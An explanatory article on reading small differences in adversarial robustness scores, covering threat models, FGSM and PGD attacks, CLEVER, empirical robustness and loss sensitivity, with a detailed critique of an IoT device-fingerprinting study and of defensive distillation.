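# Reading small differences in adversarial robustness scores

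## The models, the scores and a table of small differences

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure this with a robustness score, which they use to compare a defended model with an undefended one. The reported gain is often only a few percent, while the score varies by much more than that from one input to the next. This makes it hard to tell whether the defence had any effect, and harder to tell whether the effect is large enough to matter to anyone who relies on the model.

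### Adversarial examples

An input altered in this way is an adversarial example. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda picture that a neural network classifies correctly. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, the network classifies the picture as a wombat. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example in terms of distance, as an input $\tilde{x}$ on which the model's output is wrong even though its distance from the real input $x$, $\|x-\tilde{x}\|$, is very small. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found such an input for every sample they tried, in every network they studied.

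Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples by searching for them, and the search is essential. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures of handwritten digits, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the digits were hardly readable, but the model still classified about half of them correctly. Distortions of about 0.06, computed for the particular model, reduced accuracy to zero.

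Why so little is enough became clearer a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a model that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the products. Shift each of $n$ features by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 per pixel, the sum moves by 10, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth. Neural networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies it in one step:

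$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, which training reduces and which is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ gets the label $y$ wrong. The attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x J$ to find which direction to change each feature to increase the loss.

### What a threat model fixes

A robustness score is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, can do and knows. Dong, Fu and colleagues set out these parts for image classifiers in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, and the scheme also applies to other kinds of data.

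An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success, and targeted if the model must give one particular wrong answer. A targeted attack is never easier than an untargeted one, because any change that produces the chosen wrong answer also succeeds as an untargeted attack.

A norm and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ define what the attacker can do. The norm measures the size of a change to the input, and the budget is the largest size allowed. Suppose an attacker shifts three features by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02, and no others. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of this change is the largest single shift, 0.02. The $\ell_2$ norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the summed squares, which is 0.03. An attacker can fix $\varepsilon$ and look for the input within that distance that raises the loss most, or drop the budget and look for the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that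 makes the model fail on a given sample. Neither problem can usually be solved exactly for a neural network, so every practical attack is an approximation.

An attacker may know everything about a model or almost nothing. A white-box attacker has the model's structure, parameters and gradients. Black-box attackers may see only the output probabilities, or only the predicted class. Others, also without access to the model's internals, can train a substitute on similar data, attack it, and hope that the same examples fool the original model.

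Dong and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them defended, against 15 attacks and found that which of two defences ranks higher can change with the budget or the number of steps the attack may take. A claim that one model is "more robust" than another is incomplete unless it states the norm and budget.

### How the models are made

The baseline model is the model with no defence. Its developers train it in the normal way, on ordinary inputs with their correct labels.

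Developers train a model adversarially by adding attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on clean and FGSM inputs, and they recomputed the attacked inputs throughout training to target the current version of the model. A baseline network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples; after adversarial training the error rate was 17.9%. Two control models trained on inputs with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked inputs, so the improvement came from the attacker's choice of direction rather than from exposure to disturbed data alone.

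Adversarial training can also improve accuracy under attacks stronger than FGSM. Dong and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, against the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step many times in small increments. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a normally trained network correctly classified 92.6% of clean test images and 0.0% of attacked ones. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 48.3% of attacked ones, which is a large gain under attack and a loss of about five percentage points on clean images.

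A distilled model learns from another model's outputs. For a given input, the first model might assign 90% probability to one class, 7% to a second and small remainders to the others. The second model trains on those probabilities instead of on the label alone. Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller models, but it has also been used as a defence, in the hope that training on probabilities gives a smoother model, whose output changes less abruptly when an input changes slightly. Dong and colleagues recount that defensive distillation later proved ineffective against a strong attack.

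### Families of score

Robustness scores fall into a few families:

- At a fixed budget, robust accuracy is the share of test samples that the model still classifies correctly when an attacker goes after each one, and attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal.
- The average minimal perturbation is the mean, over samples, of the smallest change that makes the model fail.
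- Gradient-based estimates use the steepness of the model's outputs or loss near a sample; the CLEVER score, for instance, estimates a lower bound on the minimal perturbation from gradients sampled around that point.
- The certified radius of a sample is a distance within which a mathematical proof rules out any change in the model's prediction.

Some of these numbers, namely the minimal perturbation, the CLEVER score and the certified radius, have a separate value for each sample. Robust accuracy and attack success rate exist only for a model and a set of samples, because a single sample under a single attack gives only a yes or a no. Unlike a published average alone, per-sample scores can show how widely results vary and whether one model beats another on the same inputs, which matters when the difference between models is small.

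The practice of reporting only an average dates from the start of the field. Szegedy and colleagues listed the average minimum distortion for six models that classify handwritten digits. Two similar networks averaged 0.058 and 0.065, a difference of 12%, with no measure of spread for either. The model with the highest average, 0.14, was the hardest to fool but also the least accurate, misclassifying 20% of ordinary test digits.

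### Spread and uncertainty

Four statistical terms recur in discussions of such averages. We can define them using four invented samples with minimal perturbations of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05.

The mean is the sum divided by four, 0.02. The standard deviation describes how far single values typically lie from the mean. To calculate it, we add the squared distances from the mean (0.0012), divide by three, which is one less than the number of samples, to get 0.0004, and take the square root, which is 0.02. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is as an estimate of the mean of unlimited samples of the same kind. For $n$ independent samples, it equals the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$, here 0.02/2 = 0.01.

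A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true mean in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For large samples, the range is the mean plus or minus about two standard errors. Four samples are too few for this approximation, but with 400 samples and the same mean and standard deviation, the standard error would drop to 0.02/20 = 0.001 and the interval would run from 0.018 to 0.022. The larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the mean, but the model's individual values would vary as much as before.

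A reader who sees "0.02 ± 0.02" therefore has to find out which of these quantities follows the ±. If it is a standard deviation, the reader also needs the number of samples.

### The device study

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) studied how to tell apart 45 Raspberry Pi devices, cheap single-board computers that all ran identical software. Their 2024 journal version keeps the title and data and expands the discussion.

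Identifying devices by their hardware is meant to improve security. An intruder can copy a password or certificate onto an unauthorised device, but small manufacturing differences between chips are harder to copy. The researchers measured these differences by comparing the timing of components within each device, for example by counting how many cycles of the graphics processor pass while the main processor sleeps for ten seconds. Over 100 days they collected roughly 2.4 million sets of measurements. Each set holds 215 values, and ten consecutive sets make one input. They trained a neural network with 45 outputs, one per device, on 80% of the data. It classified 96% of the remaining inputs correctly overall, and 80% for the device with the lowest accuracy. The researchers proposed accepting a device's identity when the network recognises at least half of its inputs.

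Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues model an attacker who wants a rogue device to pass as a legitimate one, so their attacks are targeted. The attacks are also white-box. The researchers picked one device as the target from each of the four Raspberry Pi types in the collection, then altered the measurements of the other devices of that type so that the network would classify them as the target. No person inspects the measurements, so the researchers treated the size of the alteration as irrelevant to the attack. For each attack method they kept the setting with the highest success rate, so the budgets range from 0.05 for FGSM to 0.6 for projected gradient descent (PGD), which resembles BIM but starts from a random point.

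The researchers compared four models: a baseline, a distilled version of the baseline, an adversarially trained model, and a distilled version of the adversarially trained model. To make the adversarially trained model, they generated untargeted FGSM, BIM and PGD examples, added them to the training data and trained a new network from scratch. Training the fourth model was unstable, and they needed several attempts to get a working network. The defences lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs by about two percentage points.

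To measure robustness apart from any attack success rate, they ran three metrics from a software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, on the test data. CLEVER appears twice, in an untargeted and a targeted form. Loss sensitivity is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Empirical robustness is the average relative size of the perturbations with which an attack, here FGSM, succeeded. The preprint and the journal version print identical values, with standard deviations in brackets below:

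| Metric | Baseline | Distilled | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained and distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, untargeted (radius 8, $\ell_2$ norm) | 0.0056 (0.0052) | 0.0058 (0.0059) | 0.0045 (0.0033) | 0.0052 (0.0043) |
| CLEVER, targeted (radius 8, $\ell_2$ norm) | 0.0218 (0.0363) | 0.0239 (0.0305) | 0.0210 (0.0243) | 0.0240 (0.0394) |
| Loss sensitivity | 5.1391 | 4.7920 | 6.8399 | 6.7756 |
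| Empirical robustness (FGSM, ε = 0.05) | 0.0616 | 0.0613 | 0.0648 | 0.0639 |

In the preprint, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues called the change in these figures not very great and acknowledged that untargeted CLEVER had got worse. In the journal version, they linked that fall to the two adversarially trained models. In the models' favour, they cited a 10% rise in targeted CLEVER in both distilled models, higher loss sensitivity in the two adversarially trained models, and an increase of about 5% in empirical robustness. They added in the journal version that the improvements may look subtle, but even marginal gains can be crucial against adversarial attacks.

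The reported percentages are correct, but the gains do not all come from the same model. Targeted CLEVER rises from 0.0218 to 0.0239 (9.6%) in one model and 0.0240 (10.1%) in another. The 5% gain is for the adversarially trained model, and with distillation added it is 3.7%. Adversarial training alone lowers targeted CLEVER by 4% and untargeted CLEVER by 20%, and distillation alone leaves empirical robustness half a percent below the baseline. The baseline's standard deviation on targeted CLEVER is 0.0363, which is larger than its average and about sixteen times the rise of 0.0022. This is a deviation across samples, so converting it to a standard error requires the number of samples, which neither version of the paper gives for CLEVER.

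The attack tests on the same four models show much larger differences. PGD succeeded in 88% of attempts against the baseline, 27% against the distilled model and about 12% against each of the two adversarially trained models, a fall of about 76 percentage points from the baseline. BIM's success rate fell from 88% to 15% and 16% on those two models. The momentum iterative method, a variant of BIM that carries over part of each step's direction into the next, fell from 85% to 19% and 18%, though distillation alone left it at 80%. On the adversarially trained models, all three success rates fell from well above the researchers' 50% acceptance threshold to well below it.

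Other attacks were weak even against undefended models. One form of the Carlini and Wagner attack, which optimises for small perturbations, succeeded in about 8% of attempts against every model. According to the paper's text, the combined model had the lowest success rate in seven of eight working attacks, but the journal's figures support only four. In one of those four, the $\ell_2$ form of Carlini and Wagner, the combined model's lead is only 0.0001 (0.0952 against 0.0953 for adversarial training alone). In the preprint, the combined model's value was 0.0956, which put it behind adversarial training alone.

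So one set of tests shows a drastic improvement, while the robustness metrics move by a few percent in both directions. Several questions stay open:

- Does a higher number mean a more robust model in every row of the metrics table, loss sensitivity included?
- Do the low attack success rates reflect a stronger model, or attacks that a better-prepared adversary would improve on?
- What does an average CLEVER score describe when the standard deviation is larger than the average?
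- How many samples stand behind the 10% rise, and did the score go up on most of them or only on a few?
- Would the four models keep their order if the researchers trained each of them again from a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training?
- And if the rise is real, would it stop a single rogue device from passing as a legitimate one?

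## What each score measures and which direction is better

A higher score means a more robust model on some measures and a less robust one on others. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) stated the direction of each measure before comparing 18 image classifiers in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* A higher attack success rate meant a less robust model, while a larger distortion (the size of the change an attack needed) or a higher CLEVER score meant a more robust one. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues state no directions in their metrics table, and they appear to have read the loss sensitivity row the wrong way round.

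Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, set out how the library behind that table computes each metric.

### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed CLEVER (short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) to estimate how far an attacker must move an input, without running any attack. The calculation starts from a margin. Suppose a model assigns a sample $x$ to class $c$. Its margin over another class $j$ is the difference between the two outputs:

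$$g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$$

The outputs are usually logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities in its last step. The prediction cannot switch from $c$ to $j$ until the margin shrinks to zero. If the margin is 3 and can shrink by at most 150 per unit of distance, the attacker must move the input a distance of at least 3/150 = 0.02.

The steepest rate at which the margin changes within a region is its local Lipschitz constant, $L$. Weng and colleagues proved that a perturbation $\delta$ cannot turn the prediction into $j$ as long as

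$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min\left(\frac{g(x)}{L},\; R\right)$$

where $L$ is the size of the largest gradient of the margin anywhere within distance $R$ of the sample. For $\ell_2$ distances, the size of a gradient is its $\ell_2$ norm. For $\ell_\infty$ distances it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, because the attacker can shift every feature by the full budget at once.

Computing the margin takes a single run of the model. Finding $L$ exactly would mean searching a space of thousands of dimensions for its steepest point, so CLEVER estimates it from random points:

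1. Choose a radius $R$ and draw a batch of random points from the ball of that radius around the sample. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5 and 1,024 points per batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at every point and keep only the largest size in the batch.
3. Repeat this for many batches. Weng and colleagues used 500, which gave them 500 batch maxima for each sample and target class.
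4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the batch maxima. The fitted upper end is the estimate of $L$.
5. Divide the margin at the sample by this estimate.
6. If the result is larger than $R$, report $R$ instead.

Random points almost always miss the steepest spot, so the largest gradient among them is too small. The fitted distribution corrects for this bias. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large batches can converge to only three families of distribution, and the reverse Weibull family suits a quantity that has an upper limit. Weng and colleagues ran a statistical test of the fit on 11 networks and found no reason to reject it for at least 93% of the images on each network.

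Scores are capped at $R$ because gradients inside the ball carry no information about the model outside it. A sample whose score equals the cap may be much more robust than the score indicates. If many samples reach the cap, the average score depends more on the evaluator's choice of $R$ than on the model.

#### Targeted and untargeted scores

These steps give a targeted score, for one wrong class. An untargeted attacker can target whichever wrong class is nearest, so the untargeted score is the smallest of the targeted scores over all wrong classes. With 45 devices, the device study has 44 wrong classes for each input, and its untargeted averages are, unsurprisingly, roughly a quarter of the targeted ones.

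The targeted score also depends on which class the evaluator picks. For Weng and colleagues' undefended convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ score was 0.156 when the target was the least likely class, 27% higher than the 0.123 when the target was the second most likely class. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues' preprint does not name the target class behind its 10% rise.

#### An estimate of a lower bound

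The guarantee holds for the true $L$, but CLEVER uses an estimate. If the estimate is too low, the score is too high. Weng and colleagues compared each image's score with the distance at which the Carlini and Wagner attack fooled the network, which no valid lower bound can exceed. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded that distance for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target, though mostly by a small amount. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4% of the images. Gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients misleading to attacks, can make its CLEVER score misleading too.

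A valid lower bound can rise while the minimal perturbation falls. For handwritten digits, Weng and colleagues compared a normal network with one that used bounded ReLU, a defence that limits how large the network's internal signals can get. With the defence, the average untargeted $\ell_2$ score rose 16%, from 0.721 to 0.833, but the average distance that the Carlini and Wagner attack needed fell 11%, from 1.500 to 1.337. An attack's distance is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, because a better attack might need less. Each network's average minimal perturbation therefore probably lies between its two numbers, and since these ranges overlap, we can't tell from them which network is more robust.

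In the device study, the gap between the bound and the perturbation that attacks needed may be much wider. Each input consists of 2,150 numbers, so an FGSM step that shifts each of them by 0.05 has an $\ell_2$ length of $0.05\sqrt{2150}$, or about 2.3. Steps of this size made the baseline model identify a rogue device as the target in 31% of attempts. The baseline's average targeted CLEVER score is 0.0218, about a hundredth of that length. FGSM is a crude attack, and better ones can succeed over shorter distances, but the actual minimal perturbation could still be well above the bound. A rise of 0.002 in the bound could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in the actual minimal perturbation.

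The radius matters here too. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues set it to 8, several hundred times the average score. In a space of 2,150 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so fewer than one random point in a billion would fall within 7.92 of the sample. The gradients used to compute the score therefore describe the model at a distance of about 8, where each of the 2,150 numbers has typically moved by 0.17. It is unknown whether the model is steeper or flatter there than at a distance of 0.02. The four models' scores can be compared with each other because they use the same radius, but not with scores computed using a different radius, such as 5.

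#### Noise within each score

Because the points are random, a second run on the same model and sample gives a slightly different score. With the same margin of 3, if the fitted upper end is 150 in one run and 156 in the next, the score falls from 0.0200 to 0.0192. That 4% drop is as large as the gap between the baseline and the adversarially trained model on targeted CLEVER.

Averaging over many samples reduces this kind of noise, but it does not remove a bias that affects all samples alike. The untargeted score has such a bias because it keeps the lowest of many noisy estimates, which is often one that came out too low by chance. Noisier estimates lower the average further.

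Weng and colleagues recomputed their scores with 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches. Most networks' scores hardly changed, but the score for the bounded ReLU network on digits kept changing as they added batches. They suggest starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score is stable. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* documentation page lists no default for the number of batches or the batch size, so users must choose both. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues give the radius and the norm in their preprint, but not these two settings. The documentation also lists a "pool factor", which by default creates a pool of random points only ten times the size of a batch. If all batches draw from that pool, they overlap, and extra batches add less information than in Weng and colleagues' version.

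### Empirical robustness

Nicolae and colleagues give this formula for empirical robustness:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\frac{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked version of sample $x_i$, and $I$ is the set of samples on which the attack succeeded. A value of 0.06 means successful attacks changed the input by 6% of its size on average. A higher value is supposed to be better, because the attacker had to change the input more.

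The average runs over successes only. Samples on which the attack failed drop out, and those are the samples on which the model did best. Consider an attack that can change an input by at most 6% of its size, and two invented models:

| Sample | Change needed, model A | Change needed, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.03 | attack fails |
| 4 | 0.04 | attack fails |
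| 5 | 0.05 | attack fails |
| Empirical robustness | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Model B is harder to fool on all five samples, yet its score is a third lower. If we enter 0.06, the largest change the attack tried, for each of the three samples where the attack failed, model B's average becomes 0.044. This is still too low because the true values for those samples are above 0.06.

If every attack fails, there are no successful attacks to average over. The empirical robustness function in another library, Holistic AI's (*Source code for holisticai.robustness.metrics.classification._binary_classification*), then returns 0.0, which is the worst possible score, even though the model withstood every attack. Publishing the number of failures next to the average is a simple remedy. *Robustness metrics*, the documentation of a small package for testing image classifiers, lists the numbers of successes and failures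 alongside the average distances over the successes.

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues do not report how many samples the FGSM attack succeeded on in their empirical robustness row. That attack is untargeted, but in their separate targeted tests with the same budget, FGSM succeeded in 31% of attempts against the baseline, 27% against both the distilled and the adversarially trained model, and 16% against the model with both defences. If untargeted success fell in a similar way, the average for the model with both defences covers about half as many samples as the baseline's, and only those where the model was easiest to fool. The reported gain of 4% to 5% could then understate the improvement.

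A single FGSM step with a fixed $\varepsilon$ shifts every feature by the same amount, so the change has practically the same length whether the sample was easy or hard to attack. The score could then differ between models only because the attack succeeded on different samples, some with larger norms than others, and it would reflect almost nothing about how large a change each model can withstand. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, the function computes the minimal perturbation for a successful attack, which suggests that the software tries smaller steps before larger ones. If so, the spacing of the steps limits how small a difference the score can register on one sample. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues report a maximum of 0.05 but not the spacing.

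Nicolae and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the model's prediction, regardless of the correct label. An attack that moves a misclassified sample into the right class therefore counts as a success. Su and colleagues avoided this by excluding images that a model already misclassified.

The unit also differs between papers. Weng and colleagues report the plain distance between the original and the attacked input, while the toolbox divides it by the size of the input. Su and colleagues divide $\ell_2$ distances by the number of pixels because their 18 models take images of different sizes. All three scores are the average size of a successful change, but their values are not comparable.

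### Loss sensitivity

Loss sensitivity requires no attack. Nicolae and colleagues define it as the average size of the loss gradient over $n$ test samples with labels $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_x J(\theta, x_i, y_i)\big\|_2$$

Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues mention gradients of the logits when they describe the measure in words, but the formula uses the loss, and the function in the documentation accepts only classifiers that supply loss gradients. They cite *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, a 2017 paper by Arpit and others, as the origin of the measure.

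A higher value should mean a less robust model, because the most that an attacker can add to the loss with a small change of length $r$ is about $r$ times the size of the gradient. A change of length 0.01 can add at most about 0.051 to the loss of the baseline, whose gradient has size 5.14, and about 0.068 to the loss of the adversarially trained model, whose gradient has size 6.84. Nicolae and colleagues describe a function with a smaller value as smoother.

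Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues read it the other way, counting the rise in the two adversarially trained models as an improvement. By the toolbox's definition those models got worse by about a third, and only the distilled model got better. With the direction corrected, the changes from the baseline look like this:

| Metric | Distilled | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained and distilled |
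|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, untargeted | 4% better | 20% worse | 7% worse |
| CLEVER, targeted | 10% better | 4% worse | 10% better |
| Loss sensitivity | 7% better | 33% worse | 32% worse |
| Empirical robustness | 0.5% worse | 5% better | 4% better |

The distilled model scores better than the baseline on three of the four metrics, and the adversarially trained model scores worse than the baseline on three. The attack tests rank the two models in the opposite order, because adversarial training cut the success rates of BIM, PGD and the momentum method by more than distillation alone did. So either the attacks or the metrics give the wrong order, or they measure different things.

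There is something to be said for the researchers' view that their adversarially trained models are more robust in spite of the larger gradients. The size of the loss gradient depends on how confident a model is as well as on how steep its outputs are. With two classes and the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class, the size of the gradient is

$$\|\nabla_x J\| = (1-p)\,\|\nabla_x g\|$$

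A model that is almost certain has a $1-p$ close to zero, so its loss gradient is small even when its margin gradient $g$ is large. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and has a margin gradient of 500, so its loss sensitivity is 0.01 × 500 = 5. A second model gives a probability of 0.90 and has a margin gradient of 60, so its loss sensitivity is 0.10 × 60 = 6. The first model's margin is 4.6 (the logarithm of 0.99/0.01), and at a rate of 500 per unit it falls to zero after a distance of about 0.009. The second model's margin is 2.2, and at a rate of 60 per unit it falls to zero after about 0.037. The second model therefore has the higher loss sensitivity, but fooling it takes a change about four times as large.

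Mistakes on unaltered inputs have a similar effect. When a model confidently gives the wrong answer, $1-p$ is close to one, so nearly all of the steepness counts toward the average. The defences in the device study raised the error rate from about 4% to about 6%. In the extreme case where correctly classified samples contribute nothing and each misclassified one has a gradient of 128, this alone would raise loss sensitivity from 5.1 to 7.7. Real data are less simple, but losing two percentage points of accuracy could explain much of a one-third rise in loss sensitivity.

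These arguments weaken the case that the adversarially trained models are less robust, but they don't make a larger gradient evidence of more robustness. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues give no reason of their own for reading it that way. The loss sensitivity row shouldn't count as evidence for adversarial training, and perhaps should count slightly against it until someone publishes the models' confidence and the gradients for correctly classified samples only.

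### Ratio scores

Robust accuracy depends partly on how often the model is right when nobody attacks it. To separate the two, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, divide the accuracy under attack by the accuracy on clean samples:

$$\text{robustness score} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

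A score of 1 means that the attack does not reduce the model's accuracy. Laugros and colleagues note that an untrained model that answers at random also scores 1, because it is just as accurate with the attack as without it. For example, a model choosing at random among 45 devices would be right about 2.2% of the time in either case, which gives it a perfect score (2.2/2.2 = 1). They therefore compare the scores of two models only after checking that the models' clean accuracies are similar.

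Working models can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 96% on clean inputs and 48% under attack, for a score of 0.50. Another has 80% and 44%, for a score of 0.55. The second model's score is 10% higher, although it classifies fewer inputs correctly both with and without an attack. Readers need both accuracies to tell whether a small gain in the ratio comes from higher accuracy under attack or lower clean accuracy.

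Scores that are not ratios have the same problem. A model that gives the same output for every input has a loss gradient of zero, a CLEVER score at the cap and an unlimited certified radius, and no attack can change its prediction.

The ratio also varies with the attack. Laugros and colleagues trained an image classifier on blended pairs of pictures with adversarial changes added. It scored 0.08 under PGD and 1.00 under the Carlini and Wagner attack. Part of the reason may be the Carlini and Wagner attack's confidence parameter, which sets how far the wrong class must lead in the logits before the attack counts as successful. Laugros and colleagues set it to 50. Su and colleagues found that with a required lead of 40, the attack almost never succeeded against one small network, although that network was among the easiest of their 18 to fool when they measured distortion. Networks differ in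 the range of their logits, so the same lead can be easy to reach on one and out of reach on another. Su and colleagues concluded that success rates at a large required lead don't measure robustness.

### Questions to ask of any score

Before interpreting a difference, a reader needs to know the score's unit, which direction is better, whether the score has a cap, which samples it omits, and whether it depends on an attack. For the scores discussed so far, the answers are as follows:

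| Score | Unit | Better when | Cap | Samples omitted | Depends on an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | share of samples | higher | 100% | none | yes |
| Attack success rate | share of attempts | lower | 100% | often those misclassified before the attack | yes |
| Accuracy ratio | one accuracy divided by another | higher, at similar clean accuracy | normally 1 | none | yes |
| Empirical robustness | change as a fraction of input size | higher, on the same samples | largest change the attack tries | all on which the attack fails | yes |
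| CLEVER | distance, in the units of the input | higher, at the same radius | the radius $R$ | none | no, but on the sampled gradients |
| Loss sensitivity | loss per unit of distance | lower, at similar confidence | none | none | no |

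## Checking that the attack was strong enough

An attack on a sample can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because one exists and the attack missed it. Robust accuracy is the same in both cases. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compared three attacks on one defended image classifier. The classifier's robust accuracy was 32.32% under PGD, the attack the defence's designers had used. It was 8.16% under an automatically tuned version of PGD and 0.71% under an attack that searches for minimal perturbations.

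### Why more samples do not help

Let $R$ be a model's true robust accuracy, and let $m$ be the share of samples that have an adversarial example which the attack misses. Then

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = R + m + \text{sampling error}$$

Since $m$ cannot be negative, an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, apart from sampling error. The same goes for the minimal perturbation. When we compare a baseline model $A$ with a defended model $B$, the measured gain is

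$$(R_B - R_A) + (m_B - m_A) + \text{sampling error}$$

Testing more samples reduces only the last term, the sampling error. If the attack fails to find existing adversarial examples for 1% of the samples on the baseline and 6% on the defended model, robust accuracy appears to rise by five percentage points even though no sample has become safe. This error is a bias, so repeating the test does not reduce it.

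For a robust accuracy near 32%, the standard error is about half a percentage point with 10,000 images and about 0.05 points with a million. With a million images, Zimmermann and colleagues would have measured 32% under PGD very precisely, but the model's true robust accuracy is probably below 1%.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known gain of this kind was enormous. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned distillation into a defence by adding a temperature $T$, a number by which the network divides its logits $z$ before it converts them into probabilities:

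$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 and 55% at a temperature of 20. In defensive distillation, the original and distilled networks are the same size and are trained at the same high temperature. The distilled network then classifies new inputs at a temperature of 1.

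Papernot and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their attack changes a few input values by a large amount and stops after changing 112. At a temperature of 100, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The estimated average share of input values that the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to 13.79% on MNIST at a temperature of 20, and from 0.39% to 2.56% on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 50, gains of 790% and 556%. These averages cover all 10,000 test images in each set, so sampling error cannot explain the gains.

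A better explanation is the attack's limit of 112 values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the limit is 14.3% of the image, barely more than the reported average of 13.79%. In a separate test at the same temperature, the attack succeeded in only 1.34% of attempts. The average therefore probably consists mostly of failed attempts counted at or near the limit.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why distillation stopped Papernot and colleagues' attack. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large to compensate. In Carlini and Wagner's replication, the summed absolute logits averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. When the temperature returns to 1, these undivided logits give the top class a probability so close to 1 that the others often round to zero,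 and the gradients of the probabilities, which the attack relied on, vanish too. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that distillation shrank the gradients by factors of up to $10^{30}$, and took this as a sign of a smoother model.

Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again before computing the gradients, and simplified the rule for choosing which pixels to change. On MNIST, their modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network it succeeded on 86%, changing 45 pixels. The distilled network was easier to attack in this comparison, which Carlini and Wagner called not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

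They made a more even comparison in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), where they introduced the attacks that now carry their names. These attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that produces the target class. On 1,000 test images from each dataset they succeeded every time, with and without distillation, which leaves only the average distances to compare:

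| Dataset and measure of distance | Undistilled | Distilled | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, number of pixels changed | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value, and their evidence for MNIST is good. They trained networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average $\ell_2$ distance to an adversarial example, although an older attack failed more often as the temperature rose. They also fooled a distilled network without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples for an undefended network and feeding them to the distilled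 one. When they required the wrong class to lead by 40 in the undefended network's logits, all of the examples fooled the distilled network.

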